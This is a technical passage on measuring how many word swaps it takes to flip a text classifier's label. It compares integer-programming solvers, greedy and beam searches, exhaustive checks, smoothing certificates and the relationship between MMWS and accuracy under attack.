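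Wide bounds weaken the relaxed problem. For a ReLU unit with $l=-10$, $u=10$ and $a=0.5$, the inequalities allow $y$ to be as high as 5 when $x=0$, although the real output is 0. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the error is at most 0.5. More slack leaves more impossible solutions with low objective values, which the solver has to eliminate by splitting.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how looser bounds affect solving time on classifiers of handwritten digits. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric bound, using the larger of the two distances from zero on both sides, the average solving time for one network rose from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds. When they instead computed the bounds over all valid images rather than only the permitted changes to the given image, it rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. For word swaps, the equivalent precaution is to compute the bounds from each text's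 own candidate lists rather than the whole vocabulary.

Solve time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLU units each, but were trained differently. The one with an average of 121 unstable units per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with an average of 546 took 136 seconds.

### When sorting is enough

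For some classifiers, the analyst can find the minimum without a solver. Let the margin of a text be the score for its true label minus the score for the wrong one, so that the label is correct while the margin is positive. Suppose a classifier's margin is a constant plus a separate contribution from each position:

$$M(x')=c+\sum_i g_i(x'_i)$$

Logistic regression on word counts has this form, and so does a classifier that averages the word vectors and applies one affine layer. (If the features record only whether a word occurs at all, two occurrences of the same word interact and the formula fails.)

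For each position, let $r_i$ be the largest reduction in the margin that any permitted swap can achieve there, or zero if no swap lowers it. Sort these reductions from largest to smallest as $r_{(1)}\ge r_{(2)}\ge\dots$ If the original text has margin $m>0$, its minimum swap count is

$$k^*=\min\{\,k : r_{(1)}+r_{(2)}+\dots+r_{(k)}>m\,\}$$

Any $k$ swaps change $k$ different positions, so they can lower the margin $m$ by at most the sum of the $k$ largest reductions. If that sum exceeds $m$, making those $k$ swaps flips the label; otherwise, no set of $k$ swaps can. For example, with a margin of 10 and reductions of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the best two swaps lower the margin by 9 and the best three by 12, so the minimum is 3. With a margin of 14, the text is unflippable, because all four swaps lower the margin by only 13.

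TextFooler can miss the minimum even here, because it ranks words by how much deleting them lowers the margin, not by how much their best replacement lowers it. Suppose the margin is 4. Deleting the first word would lower it by 3, but the best replacement lowers it by only 1. Deleting the second word would lower it by 2, but the best replacement lowers it by 5. TextFooler replaces the first word, which brings the margin to 3, and then the second, which brings it to −2. Replacing only the second word would have brought the margin to −1, so one swap was enough.

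If every unit in a ReLU network is stable for a text, meaning that it stays active or stays inactive across all the permitted versions of that text, the network is linear over those versions. For the architecture in the 2022 paper, the margin is then a sum over positions, so sorting the positions by how much their best swap lowers the margin gives the exact minimum number of swaps.

### Why greedy search fails when words interact

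An obvious improvement on TextFooler is a greedy search that measures the real effect of every available swap and always makes the one that lowers the margin most. When the margin is a sum over positions, this is the same as sorting and finds the minimum. It can fail once the effect of one swap depends on another, as in this invented example with three possible swaps, a, b and c:

| Swaps made | Margin | Label |
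|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | correct |
| a | 6 | correct |
| b | 8 | correct |
| c | 8 | correct |
| a and b | 3 | correct |
| a and c | 3 | correct |
| b and c | −1 | wrong |
| a, b and c | −2 | wrong |

Greedy search starts with swap a, which lowers the margin to 6, while b or c would lower it only to 8. Adding b or c then lowers it to 3. The label is still correct, so the search makes the last swap and reaches −2 after three swaps. The minimum is two, because b and c together lower the margin to −1 and no single swap changes the label.

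Swaps b and c each lower the margin by 2 on their own, but together they lower it by 11. This can happen when a review contains two words of praise, either of which is enough to keep the classification positive, so replacing only one has little effect. A single ReLU unit can produce this pattern if its output stays at zero until both swaps are made.

Trying to undo each swap at the end would correct greedy search's result in this case, because removing a leaves b and c, which still flip the label. But this check can only remove swaps from the set the search has already found. If greedy search had flipped the label by swapping other words and never tried b and c together, the check would not find that pair.

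In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the smallest number of yes-or-no features that one must flip to change a classifier's output. Flipping a feature corresponds to swapping a word that has exactly one alternative. They proved that for a linear classifier, flipping features in order of importance finds this minimum quickly. For ReLU networks, even those with only a few layers, they proved that deciding whether $k$ flips are enough is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, so a solver may still be fast on the networks and texts that people actually test.

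### What the 2022 test found

Tomonari and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to run the program on 500 texts from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences averaging nine words, and on 1,000 IMDb reviews. They gave TextFooler the same candidate lists. They report that solving took a few seconds per text, and the axes of their solving-time plots are marked up to 0.3 seconds for SST-2 and 4 seconds for IMDb. At four seconds each, 1,000 reviews would take a little over an hour, although the paper doesn't say what computer they used.

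For these classifiers, TextFooler flipped the same share of texts as the exact search, but it used more swaps. On SST-2, the baseline model still labelled 28.0% of the texts correctly after either attack, and the two attacks also had matching results on the two adversarially trained models. On IMDb, neither attack left any texts correctly labelled.

In the review of the "charming and often affecting journey", for example, TextFooler used four swaps instead of the minimum three, because it replaced "journey" as well as the three words the exact search changed. Tomonari and colleagues plot the extra swaps for each dataset, on axes marked up to 3 for SST-2 and 15 for IMDb, but don't state an average. One would expect the larger excess on IMDb, since a long review offers more chances to make a swap that later turns out to be unnecessary.

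Anyone can easily confirm that the reported number of swaps is enough by running the classifier on the altered text and counting the changed words. The claim that no smaller number works is harder to check, because it depends on the bounds, the encoding and the solver all being correct. Incorrect proofs are a practical concern, and two benchmarks in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks, exist mainly to catch them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one that consists entirely of networks with known but well-hidden failures, so a program that declares any of them safe probably has a bug. An analyst can test a word-swap program in a similar way by comparing its answers on short texts with those from an exhaustive search.

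### Which classifiers the method can handle

The network in the 2022 test was very small, with about 66,000 parameters. It accepted up to 200 words and represented each as a vector of two numbers. The vectors for its 20,000-word vocabulary made up 40,000 of the parameters. The network fed the 400 numbers for each input into one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, followed by two outputs. Its clean accuracy on IMDb was 81.9%, compared with 89.2% for the convolutional network that Jin and colleagues attacked.

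Using only two numbers per word probably limited the network's accuracy more than it helped make the program solvable. The analyst can calculate in advance what each candidate word contributes to each hidden unit, so longer word vectors would add no binary variables. More hidden units or layers would add binary variables, and more layers would also loosen the bounds. Tomonari and colleagues did not test how quickly solving times grow with the number of units or layers.

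The encoding also requires a piecewise-linear network, one built only from linear operations and functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU and the maximum. Convolution, average and maximum pooling, and the shortcut connections in residual networks all qualify. The network can still end in a softmax, which turns scores into confidence percentages, because this doesn't change which label scores highest. The method therefore suits, in principle, a convolutional text classifier with ReLU units, but it doesn't suit BERT or a recurrent network with the usual smooth gates.

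Tjeng and colleagues solved programs for an image network with more than 100,000 ReLU units, reaching their time limit on only 0.31% of images. But that network was trained to make proofs easier, and each pixel could change only slightly. A word swap replaces a whole vector, and the search for a minimum lets every replaceable word change, so the bounds will often be wider, leaving more units unstable.

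BERT and other transformers add a further difficulty, because two steps in their attention layers are not piecewise linear. To compute how strongly each word influences the others, these layers multiply vectors that both depend on the text, then apply a softmax in the middle of the network. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found exact minimum changes for a transformer by replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute, and using a solver that accepts products of variables. Their model had about 1,600 neurons and predicted from driving data whether a car was about to leave its lane. Although they allowed changes only to the last of ten time steps, the program needed about 2,500 binary variables. On five test inputs, their best combination of speed-ups took 223 seconds on average, and in a larger comparison some inputs took more than an hour.

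One of those speed-ups should suit word swaps. Liao and colleagues first search close to the original input and move outwards only if they find nothing. For text, this would mean checking whether one swap is enough, then two, and so on. Limiting the number of swaps also tightens the bounds on the hidden units, because fewer words can change at once.

Exact solvers do not appear to have scaled to full-sized text classifiers by 2026. In the 2025 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, used integer programming only for smaller networks. The competition's one text benchmark, safeNLP, uses a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters. A large language model turns each sentence into a vector, but the proof covers only the small classifier, which receives a 30-number version of that vector. The proof also concerns boxes drawn around groups of these vectors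 rather than a number of changed words. The vision transformers in a separate benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make proofs feasible. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few studies that verify transformers and treats the subject as a crucial area for future research.

Text classification already had proofs of bounds on robustness, though not of exact minimums, when Tomonari and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no method could strictly evaluate robustness in the field. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proved, for certain texts and networks, that replacing any one word with any other word leaves the label unchanged. If such a text is correctly labelled, its minimum swap count is at least 2, whatever the candidate lists contain.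 More recently, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) computed bounds for transformers in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, in the form of ranges that are certain to contain a network's outputs. They report tighter ranges than earlier methods, with a larger improvement in deeper networks.

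## Bounding the minimum for larger models

Integer programs can't yet find the minimum number of word swaps for BERT, but an analyst can still compute upper and lower bounds on it. This requires only the labels the classifier assigns to texts, so it works on networks of any size or design.

### What an attack proves and what a full check proves

Any successful attack gives an upper bound, however wasteful its search, while a failed attack gives no bound at all.

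A lower bound comes from running the classifier on every version of the text with $r$ or fewer swaps. If it labels all of them correctly, the minimum is at least $r+1$. For a text with $m$ replaceable words and $c$ alternatives for each, the number of versions to check is

$$N=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\binom{m}{k}\,c^{k}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $k$ words to replace, and $c^k$ counts the ways to fill those positions. With 10 replaceable words and five alternatives each, there are 45 pairs of positions and 25 ways to fill each pair, which makes 1,125 versions with exactly two swaps. The totals grow quickly for longer texts:

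| Swaps checked | 10 replaceable words | 100 replaceable words |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 50 | 500 |
| up to 2 | 1,175 | 124,250 |
| up to 3 | 16,175 | about 20 million |
| up to 4 | 147,425 | about 2.5 billion |

A good attack reduces the work of proving a minimum. If an attack on the longer text succeeds with three swaps, the analyst needs to check only the 124,250 versions with one or two swaps to find out whether three is the minimum. If the attack needs eight, the analyst would have to check every version with up to seven swaps, or about $10^{15}$ versions.

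Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that for any fixed $r$ the number of versions grows only polynomially with the length of the text. This doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, where the number of changes is part of the problem and can grow with the input. Polynomial growth also helps little in practice, because the polynomial has degree $r$.

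These papers use similar terms for different quantities, so readers need to check which quantity each paper bounds. Yang and colleagues report a maximum safe radius, the largest number of swaps that can never change the label, so the minimum swap count is one higher. Other researchers use nearly the same name for the minimum swap count itself.

### A search that keeps several versions

To get tighter upper bounds than TextFooler, which follows a single version of the text, Yang and colleagues designed a search that carries many versions forward at once. They call it pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP), because it resembles a standard method that builds the best solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller ones. It starts with only the original text and repeats four steps:

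1. Keep the $K$ versions in which the classifier is least confident of the true label, and discard the rest.
2. Look ahead to choose the next position. For each position not yet considered, take a sample of the kept versions, try every candidate there, and record the lowest confidence in the true label. Choose the position with the lowest value.
3. Combine every kept version with every candidate for that position. The original word counts as one of the options, so a version can pass through this step unchanged.
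4. If the classifier mislabels any of the new versions, and no more than a set share of its words has changed, return the best one. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

The search fails if it runs out of positions.

Because the original word stays available, a version can have fewer swaps than there have been rounds, so the search can drop a swap that looked promising early on. In the earlier example where greedy search used three swaps instead of two, PDP finds the right pair if it keeps at least three versions per round and returns the successful version with the fewest swaps.

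If PDP kept every version, it would always find the minimum, but the number of versions would grow exponentially. It keeps only $K$ so that the computation stays manageable, but it can then miss the minimum, so the result is still only an upper bound.

Yang and colleagues compared PDP with TextFooler and a particle swarm search, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far. All three used the same candidate lists, with at most five alternatives per word. The targets were BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. Each search attacked 1,000 correctly labelled IMDb reviews per classifier, and an attack counted as a success only if it changed less than 25% of the words.

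| Search on IMDb | BERT: reviews flipped | BERT: words changed | BiLSTM: reviews flipped | BiLSTM: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 71.4% | 8.47% | 85.4% | 6.78% |
| Particle swarm | 87.1% | 4.31% | 94.7% | 4.58% |
| PDP | 89.9% | 2.87% | 98.9% | 3.11% |

PDP alone used the fewest swaps on 498 of the reviews for BERT and 599 for the BiLSTM, and neither rival did so on any review. PDP's advantage over TextFooler on BERT is probably larger than the difference between their averages. Each average covers only successful attacks, and PDP's includes reviews that TextFooler couldn't flip, which are likely to need more swaps.

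The choice of search matters much less on short texts, because a review of 20 words leaves little room for unnecessary swaps. PDP flipped 621 of the MR reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, but it used fewer swaps than every other search on only 30 of them.

PDP changed an average of 4.52 words per successful attack on BERT, which is 2.1% of the average IMDb review length of 215 words. The 2.87% figure can also be right if it is an average of the percentages for each review, because a few swaps make up a large share of a short review. Multiplying an average percentage by an average length can therefore give the wrong number of swaps (6.2 in this case), so anyone estimating MMWS should record the number of words changed.

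### How far exhaustive checking gets

To find lower bounds, Yang and colleagues ran the full check described above. Where they had access to the network's gradients, they could test the most sensitive positions first, so that the check would stop early if any version was mislabeled. If no version is mislabeled, the order makes no difference because the program has to try them all. The completed list of versions proves the bound, and anyone can verify it using only the classifier, without trusting a solver.

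The table gives the share of texts for which the check found no wrong label, with the average time per proof in brackets.

| Swaps checked | BERT, IMDb | BiLSTM, IMDb | BERT, MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 87.34% (3 s) | 84.41% (0.1 s) | 80.00% (0.2 s) |
| up to 2 | 74.09% (247 s) | 68.01% (3 s) | 60.00% (2.5 s) |
| up to 3 | 61.52% (6,448 s) | 54.50% (953 s) | 43.50% (21 s) |
| up to 4 | not reported | not reported | 32.50% (46 s) |

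BERT's minimum is at least four for 61.52% of the IMDb reviews, but each proof took an average of an hour and 47 minutes. Yang and colleagues omitted the four-swap results for IMDb because the check took too long. The drop from each row to the next is the share of texts with a particular exact minimum, and these shares also bound the mean.

On MR, finding a wrong label with up to four swaps took an average of 257 seconds, while proving that none existed took only 46 seconds, even though a proof has to try every version. The texts that passed probably had few replaceable words, and so few versions to check. Some of BERT's apparent robustness on these texts may come from short candidate lists.

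Yang and colleagues say they checked 200 texts for each dataset, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.5. This is true of the MR figures but not the IMDb figures. If some IMDb reviews were left out because they took too long to check, the remaining ones would be shorter than usual, and the percentages would not describe the whole dataset.

### TextVerifier's closing bounds

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, combine the search and the check in one program. It alternates between the two, so that the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls until they meet. It proceeds as follows:

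1. Try every single swap. If one changes the label, the minimum is 1 and the program stops.
2. If none does, rank the swaps by how much each lowered the classifier's confidence. Apply them to the same text one after another until the label changes. The number of changed words is an upper bound.
3. Restore words that the flip doesn't need. The program puts each original word back on its own to measure how much the wrong label depends on the swap. It then restores the words cumulatively, starting with the least important, and returns the version with the most restored words that still has a wrong label.
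4. Repeat the procedure with pairs of swaps, then with triples, and so on. If a check finds a wrong label, the minimum is the number of swaps in that check.

For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the upper bound after the first round was 9 and the reported lower bound was 1. The bounds met at 3 when the program checked triples. (Ruling out all single swaps actually proves that the minimum is at least 2, so the reported lower bounds are one too low until the two meet.)

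An analyst can stop the program at any time and still have a valid range for each text. Restoring words also takes little computation and can be added to any attack, but it can't introduce new swaps. In the review of the "fish-out-of-water story", it could not have found the single swap replacing "funny" with "hilarious", because TextFooler had not replaced "funny".

In one test with 1,000 texts, BERT labelled almost 900 correctly. The bounds met for more than 850 of these once the program had checked pairs, so one or two swaps were enough to flip nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues, also using BERT, found a flip within two swaps for only 26% of IMDb reviews and 40% of MR reviews. The candidate lists probably explain much of the gap, since Sun and Ruan allowed up to 50 synonyms per word on MR and 20 on their other datasets.

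Sun and Ruan acknowledge that long texts and long candidate lists make the bounds slower to compute, and they limited both. They restricted IMDb, Yelp and AG News texts to 50 words and MR reviews to 100. Their IMDb results therefore concern texts about a quarter as long as the average full review, and can't be used as minimums for full reviews.

### When loose bounds reverse a ranking

If every upper bound were too high by the same amount, it would still rank classifiers correctly. Sun and Ruan's results on AG News suggest that the error can vary enough between classifiers to change the order. They compared TextVerifier's upper bounds after the first round with the number of words that six existing attacks changed:

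| Average words changed, AG News | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 5.96 | 7.20 | 5.98 |
| TextBugger | 7.30 | 6.72 | 7.48 |
| Particle swarm | 9.22 | 7.60 | 7.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 6.48 | 5.48 | 6.59 |
| PWWS | 6.67 | 5.59 | 6.43 |
| TextFooler | 8.82 | 5.87 | 6.93 |
| TextVerifier | 3.67 | 2.72 | 3.76 |

(The CNN is a convolutional network and the LSTM a recurrent one.)

The CNN looks the most robust of the three models under the genetic attack, which breeds altered texts over many generations, but the least robust by TextVerifier's bounds. Its average is 7.20 words under the attack and 2.72 by the bounds. The ranking changes because this gap of 4.48 words is much larger than the gaps for BERT (2.29) and the LSTM (2.22).

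The CNN is the weakest classifier under TextVerifier and the other five attacks, but the order of the other two classifiers depends on the attack. BERT's average is almost two words higher than the LSTM's under TextFooler, but slightly lower under TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Under TextVerifier, the two averages differ by only 0.09 words. With standard deviations of about three words, that gap would be within sampling error even over 1,000 texts.

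The table gives reason for caution, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the attacks allow different kinds of changes. TextBugger edits characters, BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model, and TextFooler and TextVerifier use word vectors. Some of the differences in the averages must therefore come from these rules. The averages also cover only successful attacks, so each cell can describe a different set of texts.

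TextVerifier's figures are also upper bounds, so the true ranking could differ from the one they give. When two classifiers are tested on the same texts and lists, their ranking on those texts is certain only if one's average upper bound is below the other's average lower bound.

### What greedy search guarantees

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove a guarantee for greedy search when the number of words the attacker may change is fixed. The guarantee concerns how high the score for the wrong label can go, not how close the number of swaps is to the minimum.

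Let $f(S)$ be the highest wrong-label score that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The function is submodular if each additional position helps less, or at least no more, when the attacker can already change others:

$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y)\qquad\text{whenever } X\subseteq Y \text{ and } i\notin Y$$

When this holds, greedy search with $k$ changes reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible with $k$ changes. This is because, at each step, some position in the best set closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best score, and greedy search picks a position that does at least as well.

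But a high wrong-label score doesn't always flip the label. Suppose the score starts at 0 and the label flips when it passes 10. If the best four swaps raise the score to 10.5, the minimum is at most four. Each greedy swap is guaranteed to close only a quarter of the remaining gap to 10.5, so the guaranteed score is about 7.2 after four swaps and doesn't pass 10 until the eleventh. The guarantee would therefore hold even if greedy search used 11 swaps when four were enough.

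The conditions for the guarantee are also narrow. Lei and colleagues prove that $f$ is submodular for two simplified kinds of network:

- a convolutional network whose windows don't overlap and whose output weights are never negative, provided that no permitted replacement lowers the response of any filter;
- a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function whose slope never increases (which rules out ReLU).

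The recurrent network attacked in the experiments had 512 hidden units. Real networks can also violate the assumption directly, as in the earlier counterexample to greedy search, where two swaps achieved more together than separately.

Lei and colleagues' own results suggest that such combinations matter. They tested attacks that could change up to 20% of the words in a text on a convolutional classifier of Yelp reviews. A greedy search that changed one word at a time succeeded on 45.0% of the texts. A version that used gradients to pick five words and then tried all their combinations succeeded on 55.9%. Lei and colleagues attribute part of the gain to noise, because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during prediction, which can hide the effect of a single swap.

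### Certificates for randomised classifiers

Exhaustive checks become impractical after a few swaps, so other researchers look for proofs that don't require checking every version of a text. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the number of edits it covers is the certified radius. A radius of $r$ word swaps means the minimum swap count of a correctly labelled text is at least $r+1$. The certificates below give only lower bounds on this minimum.

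Randomised smoothing is the approach that scales best. It replaces the original classifier with one that makes many randomly altered copies of the text, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label. In *CERT-ED* (2024), the alterations are random deletions.

Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. If the deletions happen to remove all the replaced words, the classifier sees exactly what it could have seen from the original text. If the program deletes each word with probability $q$, this happens with probability $q^{r}$. The attacker can therefore influence at most the remaining share of the votes. No label's share can move further than that in either direction, a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also sets out:

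$$\bigl|V(x')-V(x)\bigr|\;\le\;1-q^{r}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the label's share of the votes on the original text, and $V(x')$ is its share on the altered one.

With two labels, the prediction stays correct as long as the true label is guaranteed more than half of the votes. If the program deletes 90% of the words and the true label gets 95% of the votes, it is guaranteed to keep 54% after five swaps but only 48% after six. The certified radius is therefore 5, and the minimum is at least 6. Even a unanimous vote would raise the radius only to 6. A higher deletion rate would allow a larger radius, but at 90% the classifier already receives only about four words of a 40-word news item.

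*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the same problem as a built-in limit of smoothing. Smoothing treats all tokens alike, including those that carry the meaning. Damaging those tokens lowers the vote for the correct label, which reduces the radius.

The certificate in *CERT-ED* covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. This does not weaken the bound for word swaps, because $r$ replacements are the worst case among all mixtures of $r$ edits. The certificate also allows any replacement word, so the bound holds for every candidate list. For a list of close synonyms, the true minimum may be much higher than the bound.

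In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the deletion rate depend on text length, since longer texts can lose more words and remain recognisable. They report that the median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that corresponds to roughly four or five more edits, because there are six million ways to replace one token and each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

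The certificates behind all these figures hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the program estimates the vote from a sample. They also cover only the voting classifier, not the model inside it, so a lower bound for a smoothed BERT does not apply to BERT on its own.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, aim to certify large language models in the same way, by hiding random words, filling the gaps with synonyms and taking a vote. Their bound multiplies the attacker's possible influence by a stability factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the number of changes it certifies depends heavily on $\gamma$. For a 20-word text with two possible labels, where each random copy keeps four words and the vote is unanimous, the formula certifies two changed words with $\gamma=1$ and 16 with $\gamma=0.5$. Certifying 16 is hard to believe when the attacker may choose any words.

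A second difficulty is that the synonym that fills a gap depends on the hidden word, so an attacker's word could still affect the copy even when the program hides it, whereas deletion removes it completely. The certificate also covers only a shortened text, made up of the words a language model ranked as most informative, and an edit to the full text could change which words are selected. These radii are therefore lower bounds on the minimum swap count only under assumptions that an analyst would have to defend separately.

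### Certificates that count characters

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) train convolutional classifiers so that a single edit can change the scores by only a limited amount. The top label's lead then shows how many edits the prediction can withstand. Calculating this takes one run of the classifier and no random sampling. On AG News, they certified a correct label for 38.80% of texts at a distance of one edit and 13.93% at two.

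Those edits are character edits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that Levenshtein distance counts the characters one must replace, insert or delete to turn one string into another. Changing "good" to "nice" takes four such edits, so a certificate for two edits doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same after this one-word swap. A swap can also count as several token edits if the model splits the word into pieces. Distances in characters, tokens and words therefore need converting to a common unit before they can be compared.

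### Edit counts on large language models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) counted the edits needed to change the judgments of models built from large language models. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, scores a chatbot's answers, and an attack succeeds when an edited bad answer outscores a good one. Their reranker, built on Qwen3-0.6B, orders search results, and an attack succeeds when an edited irrelevant passage ranks first. Neither model is a text classifier in the usual sense, but each has a clear point at which its judgment is wrong.

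The search keeps 16 versions of the text at each step, tries 16 edits on each, and stops after 512 steps. One attack, HotFlip, uses the network's gradients to pick replacement tokens. The other uses words or tokens that a masked language model predicts for the position being replaced. The table gives the average number of steps, with the success rate in brackets.

| Model | HotFlip | Masked language model |
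|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary training | 93.8 (95.3%) | 48.6 (99.3%) |
| Reward model, combined adversarial training | 272 (64.7%) | 83.1 (97.0%) |
| Reranker, ordinary training | 61.8 (97.9%) | 87.6 (93.8%) |
| Reranker, combined adversarial training | 151 (94.5%) | 116 (92.4%) |

These are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The search can edit the same word more than once, so 48.6 steps may mean fewer than 48.6 changed words. The search also starts from a bad answer or an irrelevant passage and has to make it win a comparison, whereas a word-swap attack on a classifier starts from a correctly labelled review. The figures therefore don't show that large language models withstand ten times as many swaps as BERT.

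The candidate words needn't preserve meaning either. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and an irrelevant passage about trees ranks first after 128 swaps. But by then the passage describes trees "planting coffee into the brain" and people falling into a coma from coffee poisoning. A reader might agree that it has become more relevant to the query.

It is also unclear whether the averages include failed attacks. According to the description of the search, failures count as 512 steps, but according to the heading of the results, the averages cover only successful attacks. For HotFlip on the reward model, the published average rises almost threefold with adversarial training, from 93.8 to 272 steps. If those averages include failures at 512, successful attacks alone took on average about 73 steps before training and 141 after, slightly less than double.

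## Averaging the minima and relating them to accuracy under attack

The minimum swap counts used to compute MMWS also determine the accuracy under attack (AUA) at every budget, because a text is still classified correctly under a budget of $k$ swaps exactly when its minimum is above $k$. An identity links the two scores and shows that the plain average of the minima doesn't exist on many datasets, so the analyst needs a substitute.

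### MMWS as the area under a curve

Let $A(k)$ be the AUA with a budget of $k$ swaps, against an attacker who always finds the minimum. A text with a minimum of 3 counts as correct in $A(0)$, $A(1)$ and $A(2)$, and as wrong from $A(3)$ onwards. It therefore adds to exactly three of these scores. Any other text likewise adds to as many of them as its minimum, so the sum of all the scores is the average minimum:

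$$\mathrm{MMWS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k\ge 0}\mathbf 1[m_i>k]=\sum_{k\ge 0}A(k)$$

Here $m_i$ is the minimum swap count of text $i$, and $\mathbf 1[m_i>k]$ is 1 if $m_i$ is above $k$ and 0 otherwise.

Classifier B in the earlier five-text example had minimums of 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3, which average 5. Its AUA is 100% for budgets of 0, 1 and 2. It then falls to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for budgets of 3 to 6, and to zero at 7. These values add up to 3 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 5, the same as the average minimum.

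On a chart of accuracy against budget, each $A(k)$ is the height of a bar one swap wide, so MMWS is the area under the curve. The height of the first bar is the clean accuracy. AUA with a budget is the height of one bar, and AUA without a budget is the height at which the curve levels off, since raising the budget beyond the number of words in the longest text allows no additional swaps.

Averaging minima is an old idea in research on images. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average, over all inputs, of the smallest change that flips its label. The paper contrasts this with the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest such distance over all the training points. Because an average describes the whole test set, it can be high even when a few texts change label after a single swap.

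### When the average is infinite

Suppose a share $u > 0$ of the texts is unflippable. No budget is enough to flip them, so $A(k)$ never falls below $u$, and its sum over all $k$ is infinite. The plain mean therefore exists only if AUA with an unlimited budget is zero. It was zero for the three IMDb models that led Tomonari and colleagues to propose the measure, but not for their models of SST-2, the set of short film-review sentences.

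For the SST-2 baseline model, Tomonari and colleagues report an AUA of 0.280 and an MMWS of 1.99. These can't both describe the full set of texts. The clean accuracy, $A(0)$, is 0.838, and each term from $A(1)$ to $A(5)$ is at least 0.28, so these six terms alone add up to at least 0.838 + 5 × 0.28 ≈ 2.24, which is more than the reported MMWS.

Tomonari and colleagues don't explain how they handle unflippable texts in the average. They describe the score as the average of a histogram of swap counts whose axis runs from 0 to 10. An infinite count can't appear on that axis, so they probably left the unflippable texts out. They could also have counted them as zero or given them some other fixed number, but that number can't have been above 5, or the average would have exceeded 1.99.

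Leaving out the texts that the attack cannot flip is risky because a more robust classifier can then get a lower score. For example, if five texts have a minimum of 2 swaps and five have a minimum of 6, the mean is 4. If adversarial training makes the second five impossible to flip and changes nothing else, the mean over the remaining texts falls to 2.

The published SST-2 scores don't show such a reversal, but they may understate the benefit of training. The table lists them alongside a recalculation that counts each unflippable text as 10, the end of the histogram's axis. The recalculation assumes that the published scores average all the other texts, with mislabelled ones counted as zero, and that none of those texts needs more than ten swaps.

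| SST-2 model | AUA, no budget | Published MMWS | Average with unflippable texts set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.0% | 1.99 | 4.23 |
| Trained on TextFooler's examples | 47.8% | 2.31 | 5.99 |
| Trained on minimal examples | 51.6% | 2.49 | 6.37 |

The best model's published score is 25% above the baseline's, but its recalculated score is 50% above. The gap is wider because training mainly increased the number of texts that could not be flipped, and the published average probably excludes those texts.

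### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, avoided the problem of infinite values by splitting robustness into two numbers. Their adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that an attacker can flip within a chosen threshold. Their adversarial severity is the average minimum among those inputs only. For word swaps with a threshold of $k$, the formulas are:

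$$\phi(k)=\frac{\#\{i: m_i\le k\}}{n}=1-A(k)\qquad\qquad \mu(k)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,m_i\le k} m_i}{\#\{i: m_i\le k\}}$$

A low $\mu$ means worse severity, since the flippable texts flip after fewer swaps. The average that leaves out unflippable texts is $\mu$ with no threshold, so it measures only severity.

Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time. They use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Their results for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, show why severity shouldn't be used alone. The threshold was a change of 20 brightness levels (out of 255) to any pixel. After two rounds of training on adversarial examples, the frequency improved, falling from 7.15% to 5.03%. But the average minimum among the images that could still be flipped also fell, from 12.4 levels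 to 11.7, so the network would look worse after training if judged by severity alone.

Yang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for word swaps. On IMDb, their best attack changed a slightly larger share of the words per successful attack on the BiLSTM than on BERT, which makes the BiLSTM look a little more robust. But both the attack and the full checks flipped more of the BiLSTM's reviews than BERT's.

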